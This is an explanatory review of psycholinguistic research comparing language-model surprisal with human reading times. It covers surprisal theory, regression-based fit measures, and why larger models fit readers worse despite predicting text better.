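# Does Predicting Human Text Well Mean Modeling Human Minds Well Enough to Infer Intent?

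## What next-word prediction measures and how it is compared with people

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network until it gives high probability to the words people actually wrote in a very large collection of text. Chat assistants begin as predictors of this kind and then get further training.

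Some researchers think that this first stage teaches a network much more than word patterns. What people think and want shapes what they write, so a good enough predictor of the words may have to represent those causes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that to predict text well, a system has to work out what it is about people, including their thoughts and feelings, that leads them to produce it. Jacob Andreas made a more guarded claim in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), that current models sometimes form rough and incomplete representations of what a text's author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations shape the words the models predict.

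If predicting human text well means modeling human minds well enough to infer intent, a system could learn people's intentions from text alone, without anyone stating them explicitly. But if the claim is only partly right, a model could continue a person's sentences almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

### Expectations, beliefs and wants

"Modeling a mind" can mean several things. A model might match a reader's moment-to-moment expectations, so that the reader slows down at words to which the model assigns low probability. It might represent what a person believes, including false beliefs. Or it might infer the goal behind a person's words or actions. People can easily mistake success at one of these for success at another.

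Different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same action. Someone who opens the left-hand kitchen drawer may want scissors and know they are there, or may want a pen and have the wrong drawer. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) treats beliefs and goals as separate causes of action. In its experiment, people watched animations of a player moving through a grid puzzle to collect one of four gems. Its computer model assigned probabilities to combinations of goal, belief and plan that could have produced the player's moves, a calculation that does not involve how surprising the next word of a sentence is.

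Even so, the most exact comparisons between language models and people are about expectations, because reading leaves a record in milliseconds.

### Writers and readers

That record is complicated to use because the text comes from writers and the reading times come from readers. A crime novelist who has planned the ending knows which name follows "the murderer was", but the reader usually does not. If a model gives the right name a high probability, its prediction is closer to what the writer knows and further from what the reader expects.

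Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, distinguishes p_C, the probability distribution that produced the texts, from p_H, the comprehender's own internal language model. Training pulls a model toward p_C without reference to p_H. Cotterell grants that p_C might still be a noisy reflection of p_H if, as some theories hold, people use shared representations to produce and understand language. But a corpus combines text from many writers, and no single reader knows everything those writers knew.

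### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

Write P(word | context) for the probability that a model gives to a word after the words before it. The word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

A certain word has a surprisal of zero, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The choice changes the scale and nothing else.) Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a text back into a number of alternatives:

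perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per word)

Suppose a model reads the sentence "The dog barked loudly" and assigns these probabilities, which are invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| barked | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| loudly | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/65,536, and the four surprisals add up to 16 bits. The average is 4 bits per word, so the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words.

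Another model might give "dog" a probability of 1/16 and otherwise agree with the previous one. Its average surprisal would be 3.5 bits and its perplexity about 11.3, making it the better language model on this sentence. But perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the words the writer chose, so a better score does not show that the model is closer to a reader. A reader who did not expect "dog" might be more like the model with the worse score.

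### Measuring the reader's side

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have several ways of getting at what a reader expected.

In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and the time between presses is the reading time. Eye tracking lets people read normally, and its most common measure here is gaze duration, the total time the eyes rest on a word before first leaving it. In the Maze task, readers choose at each step between two words, only one of which can continue the sentence, and the measure is how long they take to choose. The N400 is a brain response, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected in its context.

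The cloze task measures people's expectations directly. People see an unfinished sentence and supply the next word, and the share who give a particular word is its cloze probability. Smith and Levy (2013) report in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* that more than 90% of continuations of "The children went outside to" begin with "play". Cloze is almost useless for improbable words, because a word that none of 90 respondents offers might have a probability of one in two hundred or one in a million. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that telling two such words apart reliably would take many millions of participants. A language model gives a probability for every word with little effort, which is a large part of its appeal as a stand-in for the reader.

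### Surprisal theory

The idea of linking a model's probabilities to a reader's effort is older than today's models. In 2001, Hale's *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* proposed that the difficulty of a word is its surprisal. Hale's model was a small grammar with a probability on each rule, and a parser that tracked the combined probability of all analyses still compatible with the words so far. Each new word eliminates some analyses, and its surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the combined probability before the word to that after it. In "the horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". The grammar gave "fell" a surprisal of 5.9 bits and no earlier word more than 1 bit.

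Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula from a more general starting point. In this account, a reader spreads belief over all the possible interpretations of an unfinished sentence. If the next word fits only interpretations that together had 1/8 of the probability, the others drop to zero and each remaining one becomes eight times as probable. Relative entropy, the standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of that change, here log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The word had a probability of 1/8, so its surprisal is also 3 bits. The two are equal whatever the interpretations consist of, provided that the context outside the sentence stays fixed while the reader takes in the word.

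In the form that researchers now test, the theory is one line:

difficulty = a × surprisal + b

Here a is a positive constant, measured in milliseconds per bit for reading times, and b is a baseline for everything else that affects the measurement for that word. If a were 4 milliseconds per bit and b were the same for both words, "dog" in the table above would take 12 milliseconds longer to read than "The".

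Levy concluded from this that surprisal is a "causal bottleneck", meaning that a system's inner representations affect the predicted difficulty only through the word probabilities they lead to. Two systems with identical probabilities make identical predictions about reading, even if one represents grammar and meaning and the other is an enormous table of counts. Reading times can therefore be evidence against a model's probabilities, but they cannot show how the model arrived at them.

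### Is the relation really logarithmic?

The equation implies that small differences in probability among unlikely words can have large effects on reading difficulty. If difficulty follows the logarithm of probability, only ratios matter. The 2024 review *Prediction in reading* explains that raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should then help a reader as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. If difficulty follows raw probability instead, the second change should help ten times as much as the first, and differences among unlikely words should have little effect.

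Smith and Levy tested this on gaze durations from 10 people who each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text, and on self-paced reading times from 32 students, after excluding three others. The probabilities came from a trigram model, which predicts a word mainly from the two before it. In a regression that could fit almost any curve, reading time was linear in log probability, from nearly certain words down to one-in-a-million ones. Shain, Meister and colleagues repeated the test in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024), using six datasets with more than 2.2 million data points in total and five language models. Plain surprisal predicted unseen reading times better than raw probability did, and better than surprisal raised to any of four other powers. A regression that could fit a curve of any shape did not predict them significantly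 better than plain surprisal.

The main dissent comes from a controlled experiment in Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*. They objected that in natural text a word's trigram probability is confounded with its frequency, which has a logarithmic effect of its own. So they put each of 216 words into three contexts. "Glasses" came after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Average cloze probabilities for the three kinds of context were 91%, 20% and 1%. On a logarithmic account, the drop from 20% to 1% should slow reading more than the drop from 91% to 20%. In self-paced reading by 216 people, the critical word and the two after it took 933, 953 and 957 milliseconds, so the drop from 91% to 20% added 20 milliseconds and the drop from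 20% to 1% added only 4. A picture-naming task showed the same pattern in all 36 participants, as did a meta-analysis of eight earlier eye-tracking experiments.

The weak point is the 1% group. A cloze score near zero lumps together words whose real probabilities may differ a thousandfold, and that is where the two accounts disagree most. Brothers and Kuperberg saw the problem and added probabilities from a trigram model and from a larger neural one, neither of which explained anything further. A stronger model changes the picture. When Shain and colleagues reanalyzed the same reading times with probabilities from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the logarithmic form won, and GPT-2 fitted the data as well as cloze did. Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, then gave the original sentences to new readers under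 an eye tracker. Buggy and colleagues found a clear logarithmic relation in gaze duration and in the duration of the first fixation, clearest of all with GPT-2's probabilities. (Shain is an author of both rebuttals, so they are not fully independent.)

For natural reading, then, the evidence favors a logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and its reading time, though the exact curve is less certain than the papers' titles suggest. Shain and colleagues found that many similar curves fit almost as well, and that with probabilities from the much larger GPT-3, squared surprisal fit better than plain surprisal.

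A logarithmic curve also does not prove that readers reweigh interpretations in the way Levy's derivation assumes. Smith and Levy obtained the same curve from a simpler assumption, that people process a word in many small fragments and get through the predictable ones faster. The fragments' probabilities multiply to give the word's probability, while their processing times add, and logarithms turn products into sums. With enough fragments, exactly how predictability speeds up each one hardly affects the curve.

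### The regression test

Researchers need a score to compare how well language models fit readers. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) follow what is now the usual procedure for computing one. One of their datasets, Natural Stories, contains self-paced reading times from 181 people for ten stories totaling about 10,000 words.

They first average each word's reading time across participants. Then they fit a baseline regression that predicts this average without using context. Its predictors are the word's position in the text, length in letters and overall frequency, along with the length and frequency of each of the two preceding words. The preceding words are included because a difficult word can slow reading of the words after it. In Smith and Levy's self-paced reading data, an improbable word did not slow readers until the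 next word, and the delay lasted for three words.

Next comes a second regression with the same ingredients plus the language model's surprisal for the current word and for the two before it. Both regressions learn their coefficients from nine tenths of the data and predict the remaining tenth, and the procedure rotates until every word has had its turn among the unseen ones. For each unseen word, each regression yields a log-likelihood, a number that is higher when the observed time lies closer to the predicted one. The language model's score is the average difference:

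gain = average of (log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it)

Suppose readers spent 340 milliseconds on a word, and the baseline regression predicted 310 and the fuller one 325. If the errors of both regressions have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the word contributes (30² − 15²) / (2 × 50²) = 0.135 to the average. A word on which surprisal made the prediction worse would contribute a negative amount.

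In most of the literature, "fit to reading times" means this score, which is narrower than the phrase suggests. Because the regression fits the coefficient a, a model whose surprisals were all half the size of a reader's would score as well as one that matched them. The score depends only on which words are harder than their length and frequency would suggest, and by how much relative to one another. The reading times are also averaged across 181 people, so the model is compared with a composite reader. Kajikawa and colleagues acknowledge the lack of individual readers in the data as a limitation.

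The test also depends on an explicit assumption by Smith and Levy that if a model and a brain both predict language accurately, their estimates should be numerically similar, however each produces them. Smith and Levy did not think that readers compute trigram probabilities. If their assumption holds, a better predictor of text should be a better proxy for the reader. In 2020 Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, compared more than two dozen models and found that lower perplexity generally brought a better fit. Oh and Linzen describe this trend as reversing in studies of more powerful models from about 2022. Wilcox and colleagues also tested the models' grammar. Among models of equal perplexity, those that scored higher on syntax were no better at predicting how long people took to read.

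## Better predictors fit readers better, until they fit them worse

Early comparisons in English suggested that better language models also predict people's reading times better. *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times* (Goodkind and Bicknell, 2018) tested seven models on 289,726 gaze durations from the Dundee Corpus, the British newspaper data that Smith and Levy had used. Four were n-gram models, which predicted each word from the one to four words before it. The fifth was a small LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The last two blended the LSTM's probabilities with those of the largest n-gram model. All seven were trained on the same 0.8 billion words of news.

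The weakest model, with a perplexity of 291, raised the total log-likelihood of the reading-time regression by 151. The best blend, with a perplexity of 73, raised it by 284. A straight line relating perplexity to gain accounted for 94% of the variation among the models, but there were only seven models, and several were closely related. The LSTM also deviated a little from the line. Its perplexity was much lower than the largest n-gram model's (113 compared with 169), but its gain was only slightly higher (231 compared with 228).

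Goodkind and Bicknell wrote that language models were still much worse than people at predicting the next word. If so, one could expect each improvement in prediction to make a model fit readers better.

Wilcox and colleagues found the same trend in three sets of reading times, using newer kinds of network trained on up to 42 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but the relationship was no longer linear. Among neural networks with perplexities between 30 and 100, the fit improved faster toward the low end of the range and showed no sign of leveling off. The type of model also mattered. On the Dundee data, n-gram models trained on the smaller datasets fit the readers better on average than the neural networks did, despite having about twice the perplexity.

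### The first exceptions

In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to Japanese. They tested 111 models each in English and Japanese, varying the type of model, the amount of training text and the length of training. In English, the rank correlation between perplexity and fit was −0.87, where −1 would mean that every drop in perplexity brought a better fit. In Japanese, it was −0.68 among models with perplexities above 400, but +0.53 among those below 400, where better predictors tended to fit readers worse. The best-fitting Japanese model was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the available text for 1,000 updates, while others were trained for 100,000.

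Kuribayashi and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal in the Japanese language. Japanese readers spread their effort less evenly over a sentence than English readers do, but further training made the models' surprisals more even. The reversal might instead have been a quirk of one small dataset, since the Japanese data contained 6,009 gaze durations, each for a whole phrase, against 214,955 for English.

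It soon appeared in English too. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, which share a design and training text and differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In 2022 Byung-Doh Oh, Christian Clark and William Schuler found that the smallest GPT-2 fit English reading times best and the largest fit them worst. This was a side result of their paper, and they did not test it for statistical significance.

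### Seventeen models in three families

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) followed this up with three families of models that anyone can download: four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.6 billion parameters), five GPT-Neo models (125 million to 20 billion) and eight OPT models (125 million to 66 billion). They compared the models on 384,905 self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and 98,115 go-past durations from the Dundee Corpus. A go-past duration is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they move beyond it, including any glances back.

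In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model improved the regression most, and each step up in size made the fit worse. The decline was roughly log-linear, so a given percentage drop in perplexity went with about the same loss of fit each time. The slope was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset. The exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07), where the line was fitted to only four points. The larger models erred mainly by assigning too high a probability to nouns and adjectives.

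However, perplexity alone does not determine which model fits readers better when the models come from different families. The two smallest OPT models predicted text better than GPT-2 models of similar size and also fit readers better. Oh and Schuler attributed this to the amount of training text, since OPT was trained on an estimated 180 billion tokens and GPT-2 on about 15 billion. But the GPT-Neo models were trained on about 247 billion and did no better than OPT.

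Oh co-wrote much of the work on this reversal, so results from other groups carry extra weight. Shain and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times substantially better than GPT-3, which has more than 1,000 times as many parameters. The smallest GPT-2's advantage over GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was not significant when the regression could fit a curve of any shape. Liu and Mei (2026), in *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*, extended the comparison to Meta's Llama models. Llama 3 8B had the lowest perplexity of any model they tested, 7.4 against 30.6 for the smallest GPT-2, but it contributed 40 to 50 percent less to predicting reading times. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found a similar decline in how well larger models predict brain scans.

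### The peak at about two billion tokens

Large models have more parameters than the small ones of 2018 and 2020, and they were trained on far more text. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the effects of these two differences using Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and the developers saved copies along the way. Each training step used about 2.1 million tokens, so the copy from step 1,000 had been trained on about 2.1 billion.

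At most sizes, that copy best fit both the self-paced reading times and the go-past durations. At that stage, model size had no systematic relation to fit. The familiar ordering, with the largest model worst, emerged only with further training and was perfect by the end.

The two billion figure is approximate. The developers saved copies at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, or roughly 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so the true peak could lie anywhere in that range. Oh and Schuler also left word frequency out of their baseline regression and acknowledge that including it might move the peak.

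Oh and Schuler argue that size matters, even though the extra training text is what worsens the fit, because small models lack the capacity to learn the predictions that separate a large model from a reader. They tested this by training eight more models, the largest of them the size of the smallest Pythia, on about 21 billion tokens each. Some of the smaller ones reached their best fit at around step 2,000 and stayed there. At the end of training, a tiny network with two layers fit readers best. Larger models fit worse even though they predicted text better, and smaller ones fit worse because they had not learned enough.

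### One curve

When Oh and Schuler plotted fit to readers against the logarithm of perplexity, the points from models of different sizes formed one continuous curve. As perplexity fell, fit improved and then worsened. On this curve, a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly can have the same perplexity and about the same fit. The older and newer studies had covered different parts of the curve.

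| Work | Models | Training text | Fit as prediction improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodkind and Bicknell | N-gram models, a small LSTM and two blends | 0.8 billion words | Rose |
| Wilcox and colleagues | Neural networks and n-gram models | Up to 42 million tokens | Rose |
| Oh and Schuler | 17 fully trained models in three families | About 15 to 247 billion tokens | Fell within each family |
| Oh and Schuler | Eight Pythia models at successive stages | Up to 300 billion tokens | Rose until about 2 billion tokens, then fell |

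The choice of readers cannot explain the disagreement, because all four rows include the Dundee Corpus. Oh and Linzen later plotted a wide range of models against the Natural Stories and Dundee data, and the fit rises and then falls in both.

A model can get better at predicting a text while getting worse at predicting how people read it, as an invented example shows. Suppose three words have surprisals of 2, 6 and 10 bits for a typical reader. A weak model that gives them 4, 8 and 12 bits predicts the text poorly, with an average surprisal of 8 bits, but it fits the reader perfectly because the regression's baseline absorbs the constant difference of 2 bits. A stronger model gives them 2, 6 and 2 bits. Its average is only 3.3 bits, but it fits the reader worse because it gives the hardest word for the reader the same surprisal as the easiest.

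The stronger model predicts the writer's words better but matches readers' expectations less well. Smith and Levy's assumption about accurate predictors can hold while models still predict less well than readers do, but a model that predicts much better than readers cannot also share their probabilities. The best-fitting model is also not a realistic copy of a human learner. It was trained on two billion tokens, which is well over ten times as much text as the 100 million words that Oh and Linzen estimate an English-speaking child has met, at most, by the age of 12.

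The regression uses only a large model's next-word probabilities, so a model that fits readers poorly could still represent, somewhere in its network, what a reader would expect.

### Had the models already seen the texts?

Memorization was a more mundane explanation that had to be ruled out. Many passages used in reading experiments are available online, so they might also be in the models' training text. A large model that had memorized a passage would assign its words very high probabilities, while people in the experiment were reading it for the first time.

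Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, checked this directly. They searched two large corpora for the longest run of tokens each shared with each passage in five English reading datasets. The corpora were the 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia and an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, with about 8.7 billion tokens. Only the Provo dataset, whose passages are about 60 tokens long, had passages that appeared in full in both corpora. Most of these occurred fewer than 10 times in either corpus, and shared runs of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice.

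They then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of the passages. The larger models still fit worse on all five datasets. Finally, Oh and colleagues simulated leakage by training the finished models on the passages for a few extra rounds. Perplexity and fit both dropped, most of all for the larger models. Leakage on that scale would therefore exaggerate how much fit declines with model size, but the decline also occurs without it.

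The search could not catch paraphrases, and the clean models were much smaller than GPT-3 or the larger OPT models. Still, the filtered training is strong evidence against the supposed cause, because the effect appeared without it. It also suggests that larger models' advantage on rare words comes mostly from learned associations between words, and less from memorized passages.

### A Chinese novel goes the other way

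The pattern is less consistent outside the standard English datasets. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pythia design in Mandarin Chinese, where two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal. They trained five models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text and saved 40 copies of each. Their eye-tracking data came from people reading a translated detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages.

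Surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in all three datasets, at every size and at every stage of training. The effect of size depended on the text. These are the average gains late in training for total reading time, which counts every fixation on a word, including later returns to it:

| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
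| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

(The gains grow with the number of observations, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.)

On the novel, larger models fit readers better throughout training. By the end of training, the largest model's fit had fallen at most 3% from its peak. On the news reports, its fit fell between 24% and 41%, depending on the eye-tracking measure, and on the encyclopedia passages between 76% and 85%. Its fit to total reading time on the news reports peaked after about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure.

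How the fit changes with model size depends on the eye-tracking measure as well as the text. On the news reports, the gain for first fixations was 42% smaller with the largest model than with the smallest, while the gain for total reading time was slightly larger. Zhu and colleagues point to an earlier study of several languages, by Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli, in which larger models also did worse on early measures and better on late ones. But on the encyclopedia passages, the fit fell by about two thirds or more on every measure.

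Genre is the most obvious explanation for the difference between the Chinese datasets, but Zhu and colleagues don't claim it is the cause. They had only one narrative text, so anything else peculiar to that dataset could be responsible. They also considered whether people skim expository prose, which would loosen the link between predictability and reading time. But the encyclopedia passages had the steepest decline, and people read them more slowly than the other two. Larger models also don't always do better on novels. One of the five datasets on which Oh, Zhu and Schuler saw them do worse was the English original of the same detective novel, Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose a different explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, a drift away from simple word statistics, but it doesn't account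 for the difference between the Chinese datasets.

The evidence on the other side also warrants some caution, because the steepest Chinese decline comes from the smallest dataset, which has only 1,812 words after filtering, compared with 46,680 for the novel.

Kajikawa and colleagues found an exception in English too. In OneStop, a 2025 eye-tracking dataset of 180 people reading ordinary articles, the second-smallest GPT-2 consistently predicted reading times better than the smallest. That is only one step up in size, and it could mean only that the peak is in a slightly different place for these readers and texts. Still, the smallest GPT-2 can't be treated as the best model of every English reader. The rise and fall in fit is a well-replicated pattern on several datasets, but nobody can yet predict where the peak will be on a new one, or whether models of a given size will be past it.

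### How much of reading surprisal explains

These comparisons all concern a small part of what determines reading time. In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023), each extra bit of surprisal slowed reading of the word itself by 2 to 4 milliseconds. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) reports a similar figure for Chilean readers of Spanish, about 1.3% more total reading time per bit, or roughly 4 milliseconds on a word that takes 300. By these estimates, a word with ten more bits of surprisal, and so about a thousand times less probable, would take about 20 to 40 milliseconds longer to read.

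The estimated size of this slowdown depends little on how good the model is. In Goodkind and Bicknell's data, a tenfold drop in a word's probability added about 3 milliseconds to its gaze duration, whether the probability came from the worst model or the best. The better models more reliably predicted which words would be read slowly.

In Liu and Mei's results, word length, frequency and the other baseline predictors explained between 6.4% and 10.3% of the variance in reading times, depending on the measure, and surprisal added between 0.7 and 2.4 percentage points. Liu and Mei refer to eight neural models but name only seven, so their exact figures warrant some caution. Much of the remaining variance comes from differences between people and from moment-to-moment changes within the same person, which no property of a word could predict. Averaging over many readers would remove some of that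 noise and make surprisal's share look larger.

A "worse fit" therefore means a smaller contribution to a modest total. When Liu and Mei tested their regressions on people whose data they had held back, the largest GPT-2's gain was about 70% of the smallest one's. Large models' surprisals still predict reading times better than word length and frequency do alone. The decline is tiny for any single word, but it is easy to detect because the datasets contain hundreds of thousands of observations.

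### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from older models, and none of the studies here includes a current frontier model. The largest models with published fits are GPT-3, from 2020, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT. The newest model in Liu and Mei's August 2026 study was Llama 3 8B, and they list Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek among the families they left out.

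Part of the difficulty is that the regression test needs a model's probability for every word of a fixed text, which companies that offer their models only as a service often do not provide. Chat assistants also receive later training that changes the probabilities they learned from next-word prediction, so a poor fit could come from that training as easily as from better prediction. The log-linear trend within each family suggests that a stronger model trained only on next-word prediction would fit readers even worse. But that is an extrapolation, and the trend can fail even for small models, as it did with the Chinese novel.

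## Why the fit to reading times gets worse

A model that predicts a text better than its readers do must be using information that they lack or cannot use in time. It may have learned more facts and phrases than any person, or it may keep a more exact record of the passage so far. A newer explanation attributes the worse fit to the readers, whose eyes may move on too quickly for their reading times to reflect everything they expect.

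### Names and rare words

To find the words for which the larger of their 17 models predicted reading times less accurately, Oh and Schuler labeled each word in Natural Stories and the Dundee Corpus by its grammatical category and its place in the sentence. They then searched for the groups on which the regression's errors grew fastest as perplexity fell. Names ranked near the top for every model family on both datasets, along with other nouns and adjectives. The regressions underestimated how long people took to read these words, and the error grew with model size. After "Elvis", a large model can give "Presley" a probability close to 1, but people tend to read a famous name more slowly than a common noun such as "singer".

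On some function words, mainly modal verbs and conjunctions, the regressions made the opposite mistake and predicted reading times that were too long. The surprisals of modal verbs hardly changed with model size, but the regression's coefficient for surprisal did. The smallest and largest models differed by less than 1 bit on modal verbs, compared with more than 2 bits on most of the noun and adjective groups.

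Suppose, for example, that readers spend an extra 30 milliseconds on a noun and 12 on a modal verb. A small model assigns the noun 10 bits of surprisal and the modal 4, so a coefficient of 3 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. A large model assigns the noun only 7 bits and the modal still 4. The best single coefficient is now about 4 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 28 milliseconds for the noun and 16 for the modal. Both predictions are wrong, even though only the noun's surprisal changed.

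Names, nouns and adjectives tend to be rarer than function words, so the problem may be more simply described as one of rare words. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) tested 25 models from four families on four English reading datasets and divided the words into five equal groups by frequency. On all four datasets, the fit to reading times declined most steeply with model size in the rarest fifth.

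Saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training show that models of every size mainly learn to predict common words in the first 256 steps. They then learn rarer words, which improves their fit to reading times until about step 1,000. From step 2,000 onward, the larger models predict rare words better than the smaller ones do, and their errors in predicting reading times grow. Word frequency therefore explains both why the fit peaks at about two billion tokens and why larger models fit worse after that.

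To find out how large models predict rare words so well, Oh and colleagues restricted the fully trained Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. Surprisal rose more for the larger models, so those models had been relying more on distant words. But even with nine tokens, they predicted rare words better than the smaller models did, which suggests that they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words. Superior knowledge and superior memory both remain possible causes.

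### Elvis Presley's birthplace

Oh and Linzen illustrate the effect of knowledge with the unfinished sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". Readers who know the answer expect "Tupelo", while those who never learned it or have forgotten it expect only the name of some city. A large model is much more likely than a person to predict "Tupelo", because it has processed far more text. Llama 3's training text contained up to 15 trillion words, 150,000 times the 100 million that a child may have encountered by age 12. Models also retain more of what they process, and sometimes memorize a passage after a few exposures.

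Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, and a reader who doesn't know the fact considers 64 cities equally likely. The word's surprisal is about 0.15 bits for the model and 6 bits for the reader. At the 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit found in natural reading, the reader would need roughly 12 to 24 milliseconds more than the model's surprisal implies.

Oh and Linzen think the way models learn makes this worse. Training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to the word that came next, which favors concentrated guesses. People's predictions are broader and depend more on meaning, so the name of a plausible but wrong city may also be easy for them to read.

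The error analyses fit this explanation, but they are indirect evidence. Standard reading datasets do not record which facts each reader knew, and rare words differ from common ones in many other ways. A better test would keep the text the same and vary what the readers know.

### Biologists reading physics

*Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times* (Škrjanec and Demberg, 2026) came close to such a test. It used eye-tracking data from 43 biology students and 32 physics students in Germany, who all read the same twelve textbook passages, six from each subject. The students read faster in their own field and slowed down less on its technical terms. Expertise shortened gaze duration by an estimated 11 milliseconds per word, go-past duration by 23 and total reading time by 81.

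The researchers then took a small German version of GPT-2 and trained one copy further on biology articles and another on physics articles. In the reader-matched condition, they paired a biology student's reading times with surprisals from the biology copy, even when the student was reading physics. On the later measures, go-past duration and total reading time, reader-matched surprisals fit better than those from a model that predicted the text more accurately. Oh and Linzen point out that some specialist training improved the fit in this experiment, but too much made it worse.

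This is good evidence that a model's knowledge affects its fit to particular readers. Both groups read the same passages, so a difference in how well models and people remember a passage cannot easily explain the advantage of matching. However, the advantage appeared in the later measures, while the decline in fit for English also appears in gaze duration. The match was also rough, as Škrjanec and Demberg acknowledge that a physics student is not a true novice in biology. All the models were small, so the experiment does not show that missing expertise accounts for the poor fit of very large ones.

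### An exact record of the passage

Nearly all the recent models in these comparisons are transformers, which process each word by taking a weighted mixture of information from the words before it. This operation is called attention, and each layer runs several copies of it, called heads. A transformer can access a word from a thousand words back as easily as the last one, as long as the text fits in its context window, whereas people forget the exact wording of what they read much sooner.

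People and language models differ in how they predict repeated text. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 participants five passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, each repeated two to four times in a row. The words appeared one at a time, and about every 13 words participants had to type the next one. For one passage shown three times, the correlation between GPT-2's word-by-word accuracy and people's was 0.87 on the first showing, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each showing, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after the first.

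Vaidya and colleagues traced this to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. They then weakened one layer's attention to distant words, by an amount chosen to match people's guesses on one passage. The model's guesses also moved closer to people's on the other four passages, but the model became worse at predicting unseen text.

Eye movements show a similar gap. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 360 people each read ten newspaper articles and then reread two of them. The researchers used surprisals from the 70-million-parameter Pythia, which fit these readers best of the 30 models they tried. When the model's context was only the current paragraph, its surprisals predicted reading times on the second reading, though less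 well than on the first. When the context also included the earlier presentation, the surprisals dropped almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times.

Half the participants saw a question before each paragraph and read to find the answer. Adding that question to the model's context did not improve its fit to their reading times. A stated goal did not change the model's next-word probabilities in the way it changed how people read.

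These experiments show that transformers recall wording far better than people do. But people usually read the texts in the standard datasets only once, and GPT-2's guesses were close to people's the first time a text was shown. If better recall causes the decline in fit on ordinary text, limiting recall should improve the fit there too.

### Shortening the context

A year after reporting the reversal in Japanese, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, removed earlier words from the models' input. In the most severe condition, a model could use only the single word before the one it was predicting. These are the gains for English gaze durations, in thousandths of a log-likelihood unit per observation:

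| GPT-2 model | With the whole sentence so far | With one preceding word |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Medium | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Large | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| XL | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Every model fit reading times better when given less context, and the largest model improved most. Its deficit relative to the smallest model shrank from 1.3 to 0.2. The Japanese results showed the same pattern, but two small models trained on English Wikipedia text barely improved in English.

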